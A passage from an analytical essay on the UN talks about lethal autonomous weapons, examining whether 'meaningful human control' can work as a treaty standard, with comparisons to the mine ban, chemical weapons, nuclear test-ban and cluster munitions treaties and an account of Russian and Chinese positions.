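Supporters of a treaty can point out that "excessive" and "feasible" also had to enter treaties before tribunals could interpret them. If states admitted only terms with an established legal meaning, they could never have adopted those two. Human control also has some basis in military practice. Armies have long limited the area and duration of attacks, and the ICRC told the September session that the measures in the draft reflected existing military practice with any weapon, according to the United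 Nations transcript.

"Excessive" and "feasible" show that a vague new term can become law, but they are examples of terms that succeeded, so they do not show that "meaningful human control" will gain enough content to be useful. In 1899, states appealed to the "requirements of the public conscience" in a clause that later treaties repeated in slightly different words, and lawyers still disagree about whether the clause imposes any duty of its own. Human control has better prospects because armies already have relevant practice, but much of that practice is secret, so courts cannot build on it.

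### Agreement on words

Diplomats often choose vague wording because states would not sign anything more precise. Miller thinks an ambiguous term can help to win political consensus but has little value as a legal obligation. The United States and a more cautious state might both sign a treaty on meaningful human control. The United States might read it as protecting commanders' intentions, while the other state might read it as requiring direct human control over everything the weapon does.

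The Geneva process has relied on open wording of this kind for years. The group's 2023 mandate, quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so governments that wanted a treaty and governments that opposed one could work on the same draft. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the review conference in November 2026 similarly gave the group two more years to elaborate an instrument and postponed deciding whether it would be binding.

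Open wording kept the talks going, but it also hid disagreements about what the group had agreed. The United Nations transcripts of the September session record several views on the legal status of human control. The ICRC said that control over a weapon's effects was not a new rule, because existing law already requires users to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. Panama said human control was neither new nor vague, calling it the product of more than ten years of discussion and of the law's progressive development. Turkey saw no new legal standard in the text. The ICRC considered all the accompanying measures required for every autonomous weapon, whereas Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations.

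The Chair also changed the description of the weapons themselves, replacing "functionally integrated" components with a "combination" of parts "operating together", and said this kept the meaning while avoiding terms that delegations might understand differently. The lawyer Aurel Sari, in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), doubts that the meaning stayed the same, since the new phrase may cover much looser networks of sensors and weapons.

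Courts can make a vague term more definite over time by deciding cases. An ambiguity that both sides have deliberately preserved is harder to resolve. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties' later practice counts towards the interpretation of a treaty if it establishes their agreement about its meaning. Suppose Turkey treats control as one optional way of obeying the existing rules, and Panama treats it as a duty. After twenty years, each could have a consistent record of practice, but they would still have no agreement. The negotiators could prevent this by stating in the text whether human control is a separate obligation, but some governments might then refuse to sign.

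## What a treaty definition has to do

A treaty on autonomous weapons needs a scope definition, which determines which weapons the treaty covers, and operative obligations, which set out what the parties must or must not do with them. "Meaningful human control" could appear in either, but the criticism that the phrase is too subjective is much more serious if it appears in the scope definition.

A treaty could be drafted narrowly or broadly. A narrow draft would cover only weapons that operate without meaningful human control, and ban them. A broad draft would cover every weapon that selects and engages targets by itself, and require the parties to keep meaningful human control over each attack. Both aim to prevent the same attacks, but they have different effects when a government disputes what counts as meaningful control. In Crootof's example, State Z thinks good programming gives a weapon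 all the control it needs. Under the narrow draft, State Z can say that the treaty does not apply to its weapon, so it owes no report or explanation. Under the broad draft, it has to admit that the treaty applies, since no person picks the targets, and then defend the control it exercises.

Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), a paper for the expert group in Geneva, described both arrangements and suggested that the line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons might fall in the same place either way. That may be true, but governments will disagree most about weapons close to the line. The broad draft gives them duties to argue about in those cases, but under the narrow draft, whether they have any duties depends on the disputed judgement.

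The Geneva rolling text follows the broad arrangement, describing the weapons by what they do without human intervention and dealing with control separately. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) quotes the Chair's April 2026 wording that human judgement and control "is needed to ensure" that the use of these weapons complies with international law.

### Why control is a poor label for a weapon

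Control is a relation between people, a weapon and a situation, so it can change while the weapon stays the same. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer (2021) gives the example of a frigate whose defences fire only at incoming anti-ship missiles and run by themselves for brief periods on the open sea. Sauer thinks people can still be said to control such a system.

Now suppose the frigate sails into a crowded strait with its defences still switched on. With ferries around the ship and airliners overhead, the crew's control may no longer be enough. Under the narrow draft, the treaty would cover the frigate's defences only while the ship was in the strait.

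A ban on producing or stockpiling weapons raises a further difficulty, because it must classify weapons before anyone uses them. Meaningful human control depends on how a weapon is used, so the test can't be applied to a Harpy loitering munition still in its crate. Drafters could instead ban weapons that nobody could ever use under meaningful human control, but that would cover few designs, since limits on area, time or targets could bring most weapons under such control.

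Sauer concludes that trying to define LAWS as a category was a mistake from the beginning. Engineers can add autonomous functions to almost any weapon. They also have no agreed line between "automatic" and "autonomous", although some governments used that distinction to keep systems like Phalanx out of the talks. Sauer prefers a general obligation to keep human control over the use of force. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini likewise value the phrase "meaningful human control" because it moves the debate away from a "recalcitrant definitional problem" and towards what people ought to do.

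These are good reasons to put human control into an obligation, but the obligation still needs a scope. If it covered all weapons, governments would have to work out what it meant for rifles and howitzers, weapons that hardly anyone in Geneva is worried about. Sauer's own description of autonomy, based on whether the machine or a person selects and engages the target, could define the scope.

That test is also unclear in some cases. The Pentagon's directive distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by whether a human operator "selects" the targets. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, objected that the directive does not specify what selecting involves. The operator might have to move a cursor over the target's image, or only say "Go" when the machine has found a single group of targets. Sari (2026) divides the duty to verify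 a target into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and identifying the particular person or object. People and machines can share these tasks in different ways. If an officer orders an attack on the tanks in a valley and the weapon picks one of them, lawyers could argue about which of the two selected it. But that is a dispute about who did what, and they could settle it without deciding how much control is enough.

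### How three other treaties drew the line

The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 defines an anti-personnel mine by what triggers it, as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". Like the broad draft, this definition distinguishes weapons that a person decides to fire from weapons that the victim sets off, regardless of whether the result is acceptable.

Even this definition can put the same object inside or outside the convention, depending on how it is set off. The Claymore is a mine that sprays steel balls in one direction. A soldier can fire it with a hand-held switch, which the convention allows, or attach a tripwire, which the convention forbids. But anybody standing next to a Claymore can check whether it has a tripwire.

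The convention's clear definition leaves out mines designed for vehicles, although they also kill people, for example when a bus drives over one. The parties still disagree about vehicle mines with fuses so sensitive that a person on foot can set them off. Some judge these mines by what they do, and others by what their makers designed them to do.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 defines chemical weapons partly by their intended purpose, because physical features could not separate weapons from chemicals with peaceful uses. Chlorine, for example, is used to treat water, but armies have also killed people with it. The convention counts every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or law enforcement, and keeps it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. This shows that a scope definition can depend on people's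 intentions and still work. It works in this case because quantity is evidence of purpose, since a hospital, for example, does not need a hundred tonnes of a nerve agent's ingredients.

The Chemical Weapons Convention required a large inspection system. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes its parts, which include annual declarations, lists of chemicals ranked by their potential for misuse, visits to declared plants, and laboratory analysis of samples. Disputes about purpose still remained. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic aerosol into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hostages, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia regarded this as law enforcement. The parties took until 2021 to decide, by a vote and over Russian opposition, that using such aerosols for law enforcement was inconsistent with the convention.

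Human control has no good numerical measure. Counting a stock of a thousand loitering munitions does not show how carefully their operators will choose where to send them.

Parties to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 promise not to carry out any nuclear explosion, but the treaty doesn't define one, as a British minister confirmed to Parliament in Hansard (1999). According to an official analysis that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has put online, the United States decided at the outset that a definition was unnecessary and would probably cause problems.

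Without a definition, the negotiators argued about what the ban covered. Jozef Goldblat (1997) describes a controversy over hydronuclear experiments, which release a small amount of nuclear energy. The United States, Britain, France and Russia wanted to keep some low-yield explosions, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. China feared that it lacked the technology for such tests and wanted to ban any test that released nuclear energy. It also rejected an American version of "zero" that allowed the equivalent of four pounds of explosive. In August 1995 France and then the United States gave up the low-yield tests and accepted a complete ban, according to the institute.

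This understanding is in the negotiating record, not in the treaty itself. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, cite officials who assured the Senate that the record rules out every yield above zero. Experiments with no nuclear yield are still allowed. Evans, in *Remedying the Limitations of the CTBT*, considers this a limitation because states can continue computer simulations and "subcritical" tests, in which no chain reaction sustains itself.

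States agreed on a zero-yield standard but still dispute whether it is being kept. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to it, which Russia denied. President Trump has since accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). Kimball (2025), who directs the Arms Control Association, proposed technical talks among the five main nuclear powers to resolve concerns about very small explosions at old test sites.

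Zero is about as precise as a threshold can be, and Russia and the United States both say they observe it. They disagree about the facts, because distant instruments can miss a tiny explosion in a sealed chamber. A big cavity also makes a larger explosion easier to hide, because it muffles the shock. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment with ordinary explosives that was meant to make such hidden tests easier to detect.

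A treaty can influence states without defining its central term, as the nuclear test-ban treaty has. Only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon in this century, although the treaty has never entered into force. But its negotiators had reached an understanding of what they were banning, and the governments in Geneva have not reached one on human control. Even a precise threshold does little to stop accusations if outsiders cannot measure whether a state has crossed it.

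### The Russian and Chinese definitions

In *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard and Goussac (2025) interviewed diplomats from every UN region and found that states are still divided on how to define autonomous weapons after more than a decade of talks. Russia and China have each proposed definitions that avoid the word "meaningful", so it is worth testing whether those definitions do any better.

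Russia's 2024 definition describes a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that carries out combat and support missions "without any involvement of the operator". Russia also wants a definition that doesn't rely on a weapon's functions alone because, as it said in 2018, a definition based on finding and hitting targets would include highly automated weapons that armies already have.

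The Russian definition excludes the Harpy because it is a munition, and Phalanx because a crew switches it on and supervises it. To be covered, a weapon would have to be something like a reusable armed vehicle that hunts for targets with nobody supervising it. Even then, whether it is covered depends on what "involvement" means. If giving the vehicle its mission counts as involvement, the definition covers nothing, because Russia says that no autonomous system works without a human behind it.

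Russia's recommended safeguards narrow the category further. Russia recommends that an operator continuously monitor these weapons and be able to stop a mission. Such an operator is involved, so a weapon with these safeguards would no longer be a lethal autonomous weapon under Russia's definition. But the definition doesn't mention targets or force, and it includes support missions. Read literally, it could cover a driverless supply truck but not the Harpy.

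The definition has also changed a good deal. The defence ministry's definition, given in the Russian Federation's *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition* (2018), allowed an "autonomous weapons system" to be under an operator's remote control, so an ordinary piloted drone would have met it. The same paper opposed any discussion of drones in Geneva.

Russia objects to the concept of a "form and degree of human involvement", yet its own definition depends on the operator's involvement and permits none. The definition resembles the narrow draft but has a stricter threshold. It is less vague than "meaningful", but it still doesn't specify whose involvement counts or at what stage.

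China set out its criteria in a 2022 working paper, one of the proposals compared in Anand and Puscas (2023), in *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies*. It divides autonomous weapons into acceptable ones, which always remain under human control, and unacceptable ones, which have five characteristics:

- They are lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control during the whole task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
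- They kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- They learn from their surroundings and can extend their abilities beyond what people expected.

On the usual reading, a weapon must meet all five criteria. An anti-personnel mine roughly meets the first four, but it doesn't learn, so it would be outside the category. The Harpy would be outside it too, because it doesn't learn and attacks only radars. A manufacturer could take almost any weapon out of the category by adding an off switch. The law of war already prohibits indiscriminate weapons, which kill regardless of their target, so a ban based on these criteria would forbid very little that is now lawful.

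The table compares both definitions with the test in the broad draft.

| Weapon | Selects and engages targets by itself | Russia (2024) | China (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Yes | No, it is a munition | No, it doesn't learn |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Yes | No, a crew supervises it | No, the crew can stop it |
| Anti-personnel mine | Arguably | No, it is a munition | No, it doesn't learn |
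| Armed vehicle that hunts alone but has an off switch | Yes | Yes, unless giving it a mission counts as involvement | No, somebody can stop it |

Neither definition clearly covers any weapon in wide use. That may be their purpose, and Russia says openly that it wants to exclude existing systems. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) reports that some delegations also wanted to leave existing weapons out of the talks. It includes a suggested description of a system with no human control after activation and no chain of command, which hardly any army would want.

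Some delegations at that meeting said that policy should drive definitions. Russia and China can reply that the broad test also serves a policy, since it covers weapons that they and many other states own. That is true, but the broad draft does not automatically ban the weapons it covers. A navy could keep its Phalanx as long as the crew controlled it adequately, so the navy has less reason to fight over the definition.

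### What an inspector could see

An inspector can learn a good deal about a loitering munition from its hardware. The warhead shows roughly how much damage the weapon can do, and the fuel tank or battery shows how far and how long it can fly. The sensors narrow down the possible targets. A receiver that only detects radar signals cannot find a person on foot, whereas a camera could be used to find almost any target. A radio link shows that somebody might be able to call the weapon back.

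These features set outer limits on what the weapon can do, and a treaty could regulate them, for example by capping flight time. But the limits a commander chooses for a particular mission are usually software settings, such as a search area, a search time of forty minutes, or one type of radar. The owner could widen all of them after an inspection.

Whether a weapon needs a person's approval to fire can also depend on its software. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, explains that the same armed drone could attack under remote control or by itself. Armed forces would consider inspection of the control program much too intrusive, and even if they allowed it, they could quickly load a different version afterwards. Altmann concludes that inspectors have practically no way to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack by itself. A complete ban on armed drones would be easier to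 check, since bomb bays and weapon mounts are visible, but around 40 countries already have them and will not give them up soon.

A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Nuclear inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). A software setting, by contrast, leaves no physical trace of this kind.

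An operator's attention is even harder to verify. An inspector could count the screens and staff in a control room, read the rules, and watch an exercise, but would not learn from this whether a tired operator in wartime looked at the picture before pressing the button.

### Logs and shared weapons reviews

Gubrud and Altmann proposed in 2013 to check human control after an attack instead of before it, and Altmann developed the idea in 2024. They had in mind a treaty that required a person to choose every target and start every attack. The scheme would work roughly like this:

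1. The control station records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the names of the operator and the commander. The weapon records when it fired.
2. A computer calculates a hash of each record, a short code that changes if anybody alters a single bit of the record. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the record.
3. A sealed "glass box", so called because its design is public, stores the codes with the time. An international organisation collects them regularly, while the state keeps the records themselves.
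4. Months later, the organisation picks some attacks, at random or because something looked suspicious, and asks for the records. It calculates the hashes again and checks that they match.

The operator's command must come before the shot, and a copy of the command's code in the weapon's box would prove that the operator and weapon were in contact at the time. Suspicious signs include reactions too fast for a person and a swarm that splits into more groups than its operators could plausibly direct. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with the cost of the weapons, since armed forces already routinely record remote-controlled attacks.

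The method would make it hard to rewrite a record afterwards, but it doesn't prove that the record was accurate when it was made. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. The records would also show the man in the room with the light bulb pressing a button, even though he has no idea what he is firing at. A reviewer could still learn something about control, for example from the information on the operator's screen and the time spent on each target. The records would show if that time averaged twenty seconds.

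Nobody commands a weapon like the Harpy to attack a particular target, so the log would have to record the search area, time limit and target profile that the commander set at launch. In some ways this is easier, because investigators could compare those settings with the place and time of the strike. But a munition destroys itself when it hits, so it must transmit its data first, and an enemy who jams the link will prevent that. Altmann says that such weapons need special rules and that researchers have yet to study systematically how states might cheat.

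Weapons reviews could supply information before an attack. Article 36 proposed in 2017 that states use these national reviews to carry out an international duty of human control. Reviewers would ask what besides the intended targets might match the target profile, whether a commander can limit the area and time of an attack enough to judge its effects, and what information the weapon sends back while it is operating. States would repeat the review whenever new software changed how people control the weapon, or when somebody connected an existing drone to a separate targeting computer. If states also shared the results, other governments could see how each one interpreted the duty, as well as hear that it had complied.

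Russia refuses to make such sharing compulsory, and points out that the existing duty to review weapons does not include it. It accepts a voluntary exchange of good practices, subject to national security and trade secrets. Anand and Puscas report that in 2022 Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States also left the sharing of experience voluntary when they proposed principles that each state would put into practice through its own national system.

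The concern about secrecy is reasonable. An enemy who knows which features a weapon looks for can hide them, or put them on a decoy or even a civilian vehicle. Altmann's delay of several months protects the plan for a particular operation, but a target profile may stay in use for years. States could still disclose less sensitive facts, such as the maximum search time they allow, how they train operators, and whether a review took place. Russia objects to any compulsory disclosure, and the need for secrecy alone doesn't justify such a broad objection.

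### Law without inspectors

Supporters of a treaty can reply that much of the law of war works without inspectors. No international body visits army headquarters to check how commanders weigh civilian harm. Gubrud and Altmann write that states regularly respect several weapons bans that have no compliance measures, including those on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) studied 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

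These figures show that states have made agreements without inspectors, but not that such agreements work. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that states have notoriously violated it. It adds that no state has ever used its right under the Chemical Weapons Convention to demand a surprise inspection of another, so even strong formal powers may go unused. The ban on blinding lasers is also a weak precedent. Sauer describes these lasers as an exotic weapon that armies could give up without much military disadvantage, whereas many armies expect autonomy to give them a decisive advantage in speed.

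How much inspection a treaty needs depends on which of the two drafts states choose. If the treaty bans possession of certain weapons, a state that secretly keeps them could gain an advantage over one that obeys, so states will want to inspect each other's stockpiles. This problem is worst under the narrow draft, because inspectors cannot tell the weapons it bans from lawful ones. A duty about how people use weapons is closer to the rule of proportionality, which investigators apply after an attack using witnesses, wreckage and records.

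Human control is harder to investigate than proportionality, though. On 28 February 2026 an American missile destroyed a primary school in Minab, Iran. Wan and colleagues cite a press investigation that blamed old data in a targeting system, which still listed the school as a military compound. Anybody could see that the missile had hit a school, but only American records could show who had checked the target and how carefully. It can even be unclear whether a weapon acted by itself. Altmann wrote in 2024 that early autonomous weapons "may have been used" in Libya in 2020.

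A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring states to keep a sealed log of every attack with a covered weapon and to produce it when there was good evidence of a violation. Outsiders might still disagree about whether twenty seconds was enough, but whether a state had kept the log and handed it over would be a question of fact. A government could then hide poor control only by breaking a clear rule. Russia would very probably refuse this duty too, since it already rejects compulsory disclosure of weapons reviews, which contain much less about its operations.

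## Whether the standard favours some states

A vague standard would do Russia little harm if other governments applied it fairly, so Russia's argument depends on the claim that they will interpret it to suit themselves. A Russian delegate made this claim in 2019, warning that the concept could serve "narrowly focused national interests". PIR Center's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024), a chapter from a Moscow research institute, makes the claim in almost the same words, but doesn't name a state that would gain from the standard or a weapon that it would unfairly cover.

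Suppose two countries own loitering munitions. The first country's munition flies for half an hour and sends video to an operator, while the second country's flies for six hours without contact. If the first country proposes that every munition must have a video link and a flight time of under an hour, its own weapon passes and its rival's fails. The proposal alone does not show bias, because short flights and video links make bystanders safer, and a neutral country might draw the same line. The evidence of bias would be stronger if the first country also wanted an exception for ship-launched munitions, which only its navy has and which are no safer for bystanders.

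A rule is biased if the line it draws departs from the rule's stated purpose in a way that suits whoever drew it. Governments can also agree on a fair line and apply it unfairly, by being lenient with themselves and strict with their rivals. Vague wording makes unfair application easier, but even a precise rule can be biased.

### The cluster munitions precedent

Russia cites the Convention on Cluster Munitions as a treaty it considers biased. The convention, adopted in 2008, bans bombs, rockets and shells that scatter smaller explosives, called submunitions. Many submunitions fail to explode and can kill civilians years later. In 2017 Vladimir Yermakov, who headed the Russian delegation to the CCW, called the convention "a politicized document". He said its definition suited certain states that wanted to keep "one-sided military and technical advantages".

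He had a point to make about Article 2(2)(c), which exempts a munition from the ban if it meets all of these conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each can detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, such as a battery that runs down and leaves it inert.

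The article requires these characteristics for the exemption in order to avoid "indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". Britain reproduced the article in its own law in *Definitions of cluster munition, explosive bomblet etc* (2010).

The German SMArt 155 artillery shell is an example of what the drafters had in mind. It opens above the target area and releases two submunitions, which descend on parachutes while their infrared and radar sensors search up to 35,000 square metres of ground. When a submunition detects something that matches the profile of an armoured vehicle, it fires a metal slug through the roof. If it finds no match, it destroys itself. Nobody approves the particular vehicle, so the shell is an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition, and its ability to pick a target is one of the reasons it is exempt from the ban.

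*Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (Jenzen-Jones, 2021) assesses five weapons of this kind against the convention and comments on a sixth, the Russian rocket in the table.

| Weapon | Maker | Submunitions | Weight of each | Exempt from the ban? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMArt 155 shell | Germany | 2 | 6–7 kg | Yes |
| BONUS shell | Sweden and France | 2 | 6.5 kg | Yes |
| SADARM shell | United States | 2 | 13.6 kg | Yes |
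| Sensor Fuzed Weapon (bomb) | United States | 40 | 3.4 kg | No |
| RBK-500 SPBE-D (bomb) | Russia | 15 | 17.3 kg | No |
| 9M55K1 rocket | Russia | 5 | about 17 kg | Yes |

The countries that asked for the exemption included the makers of two of these shells. The Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Final Document* (2008) reproduces their proposals. Germany wanted to exempt munitions with fewer than a certain number of submunitions, which it left blank, if each submunition could hit a single point and had both safety mechanisms. Sweden wanted the exemption to require sensors or other internal guidance, and also electrical safety mechanisms, because batteries always run down. France and Switzerland, where the German shell is in service, made similar proposals. Each of the four countries proposed an exemption that would cover weapons in its own arsenal.

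Russia, China and the United States do not appear in the attendance lists, so none of them was in Dublin to argue for its own cluster munitions. None could have blocked the text alone, because the rules let a two-thirds majority decide if agreement failed. But Ireland invited any state to take full part if it endorsed a declaration in favour of banning cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm, so Russia's absence was at least partly its own choice.

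The details of the exemption fit Russia's charge less well. The American bomb fails on both number and weight, although many American allies took part in the negotiations and Jenzen-Jones considers it the most precisely delivered weapon of the five. The Russian rocket passes if its submunitions have the self-deactivating feature, which Jenzen-Jones could not confirm. If the Europeans had wanted to protect only their own shells, a limit of two submunitions would have been enough. They also gave up far more than they kept. Germany destroyed more than 60 million submunitions under the convention, while the German manufacturer had made a little over 20,000 of the exempt kind by 2007.

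Russia has a better case on the numerical limits. Jenzen-Jones reports the criticism that the limits on number and weight are largely arbitrary, because neither has been shown to serve the convention's purpose. Suppose one submunition in twenty neither explodes nor destroys itself. Thirty submunitions will then leave one and a half duds on average, whether they arrive in two Russian bombs or in fifteen German shells. The limit on number reduces the danger only if it leads armies to fire fewer submunitions in total. It also favours armies that deliver submunitions by artillery shell, and puts both American and Russian bombs at a disadvantage.

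The exemption also favours richer armies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019), China, Russia and South Korea say they cannot afford to replace all their submunitions with "smart" ones. A 2002 American memo cited by Jenzen-Jones put the price of a SMArt shell at $50,000 to $60,000 and a BONUS shell at $25,000 to $35,000. Ukraine has fired both kinds at Russian vehicles since 2022, so Russia's complaint about a one-sided advantage has some substance, whatever the drafters intended.

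A requirement of human control might have a similar effect. A rich army can more easily pay for extra operators, better intelligence and radio links that resist jamming. But control is not always expensive. Some of the cheapest weapons used in Ukraine, including fibre-optic drones, stay under an operator's control until they hit.

The cluster munitions precedent doesn't support the charge of subjectivity, however. Anyone can count a weapon's submunitions and weigh one, and everyone who does this with the RBK-500 will find that the ban covers it. If the drafters favoured themselves, they did so through exact numbers. Replacing "meaningful" with precise criteria would therefore not protect Russia from a biased treaty, although it would make the bias easier to see. Russia's veto under the consensus rule is what protects it in Geneva. The PIR Center chapter warns against moving the talks elsewhere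 and repeating what happened with the cluster munitions ban, which suggests that losing this veto is a large part of the worry.

### The dispute over "identify"

States at the Geneva talks have also disagreed about which weapons the text should cover. In the spring of 2025 the rolling text described LAWS as weapons that can "select and engage" a target without human intervention. Varella writes that Israel, South Korea and Singapore wanted to restore a third verb, "identify", from an earlier draft. The United States agreed, and said the expert group had already accepted in 2019 that identifying targets was an essential characteristic. The extra verb adds a condition, so it can only shrink the set of weapons the text covers.

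The American delegation wanted this because it would leave out simple contact mines, which explode when something touches them, without identifying anything. The delegation preferred to exclude these mines because they are more than a century old and have their own rules. South Korea made a similar argument.

Austria objected that the verb would exclude much more than mines. It said that only one of the five loitering munitions described in the Chair's background paper would still count as an autonomous weapon. But the United States told the same meeting that loitering munitions can generally identify their targets.

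The two governments probably meant different things by "identify". Before a crew launches a Harpy, people have already decided that enemy radars are targets, and the munition then searches for one. The Harpy identifies targets if the word means finding an object that fits the profile, but if it means deciding what counts as a target, people have done that in advance and the text doesn't cover the Harpy. Aware of this risk, the ICRC preferred a single term for the whole process, and said that if the group kept two, identification had to mean searching for and discovering the object.

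Others opposed the verb for different reasons. Ireland wanted to start with a broad description and let states agree on exceptions later. Article 36 feared that the text would cover only very complex, futuristic systems. The ICRC added that the crudest weapons, which are set off by something in their surroundings, are probably the most indiscriminate, so excluding them for being simple made little sense.

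States' positions do seem to match their interests here. Israel, South Korea, Singapore and the United States all remain outside the Mine Ban Convention, while Austria, Brazil and Ireland, which argued for the wider description, all belong to it. Israel also makes the Harpy. But seven governments are a small sample, and a general dislike of weapons treaties could explain both why a state stayed out of one and why it wants the next one to be narrow. The United States also volunteered in its statement that loitering munitions and guns like the Phalanx meet the narrower description, which would be odd if it were trying to keep its own weapons out of the treaty.

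The argument continued at the September 2025 session and was among the most debated issues of the week, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. By December the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) read "identify, select, and engage". The Chair explained in January that he had added a subparagraph to address the fear that the verb would narrow the scope, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. This did not settle the matter, and he made further suggestions about the description on 31 August 2026, the first day of the final session, according to a document list from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

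According to a United Nations transcript, the Chair then read an explanation into the record. It distinguished between attack planners picking out a particular group of targets themselves, such as one enemy formation, and giving the weapon a class of targets to choose among. A weapon that chooses within a class remains covered, so a Harpy looking for any enemy radar should still count. The text includes the word "identify", as some governments wanted, but the Chair's reading removes much of the effect that others feared.

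### Definitions that suit their authors

Russia's definition of LAWS excludes munitions, although Russian forces have used loitering munitions in large numbers in Ukraine. The PIR Center chapter observes that some states try to define autonomous weapons so narrowly that few systems qualify, but it later presents the Russian definition, including the exclusion of munitions, as a way to make the debate more specific.

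China is more open about its interests. In 2024 it told the UN Secretary-General that general prohibitions and restrictions could undermine states' legitimate defence capabilities, according to Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024). China proposed banning only an "unacceptable" class of weapons, and hardly any existing weapon meets its criteria for that class.

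National discretion serves a government even more directly than a narrow definition does, because the government has nobody to persuade.

American policy is also hard to reconcile with the suspicion that a control standard is a tool of Russia's rivals. The United States would probably support a standard that mainly held back Russia, but it too opposed the compromise wording on human control, and ThePrint reported in March 2026 that both countries opposed new binding rules.

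The roles are reversed in the dispute over weapons in space. In 2008 Russia and China proposed a treaty against placing weapons in orbit and using force against objects in space, and they revised the draft in 2014. The United States objected that states would have no way to verify compliance and that the draft would let them keep building and testing missiles that destroy satellites from the ground. The draft's limits seemed to the United States to be set so that they spared Russian and Chinese weapons. China had destroyed one of its own satellites with such a missile in 2007, and Russia did the same in 2021.

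Russia and China could answer that the American position is equally convenient for the United States, which plans to put missile interceptors into orbit that their draft treaty would presumably forbid. The United States had already shown in 1985 and 2008 that it could shoot down satellites when it promised in 2022 to stop destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles and proposed a UN resolution asking other states to do the same. Russia and China voted against the resolution. Each side has proposed a ban that would restrict its rival more than itself. The American objection to the draft treaty is still good, because a missile launched from the ground can fill an orbit with debris just as a weapon already in space can.

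### Explanations of Russia's position

The most common explanation for Russia's position is military advantage. Russian forces have tried out robotic vehicles in Syria, and in 2020 President Putin named uncrewed aircraft and automated control systems as priorities for the armed forces. Russia is behind the United States and China in artificial intelligence, and since 2022 sanctions and the departure of specialists have made it harder to catch up. On this account, Russia resists limits to avoid falling further behind.

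Domestic interests in Russia also favour autonomous weapons. Arms manufacturers want to sell what they develop, and machines appeal to an army with a very long border to guard and high personnel costs. Some analysts add that Russian leaders may worry about incompetence or disloyalty in the lower ranks, which would make a machine seem more dependable than a conscript.

Some scholars of international relations consider these explanations incomplete, because a country that is behind in an arms race has a reason to want limits on those ahead. Weakness alone should therefore have made Russia more interested in a treaty. These scholars instead explain Russia's position by its image of itself as a great power. In this view, its leaders want a world with several centres of power, in which no group of states sets rules for the rest, and they want other great powers to treat Russia as an equal. Russia's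 complaints that others are politicising the Geneva talks are consistent with this view. It made similar complaints about proposals on vehicle mines and about the cluster munitions convention, and for years it opposed even a voluntary code of conduct on autonomous weapons.

The argument about losing the race has two weaknesses. Limits help a country that is behind only if the countries ahead obey them, and it is hard to check whether a drone attacks by itself, so a government that expects its rivals to cheat may prefer no limits. Autonomy is also useful to Russia now, whatever its place in the race, because a drone that finds its own target can keep going when the enemy jams its radio link.

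The identity account explains how Russia argues better than it explains what Russia decides. India, Israel and the United States have also resisted binding rules, though their histories and ideas of their place in the world differ. If Russia mainly wanted to be treated as an equal, the CCW should suit it well, because every state there has the same veto. Yet at the review conference in November 2026 it reportedly refused a mandate to negotiate "by consensus", under which it could have blocked any text it disliked. That looks more like an attempt to avoid rules than to help write them. Defenders of the account could reply that a great power also resents having to justify its weapons to others, but the account then predicts almost the same behaviour as military interest, and the evidence can hardly separate the two.

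### What an interested motive proves

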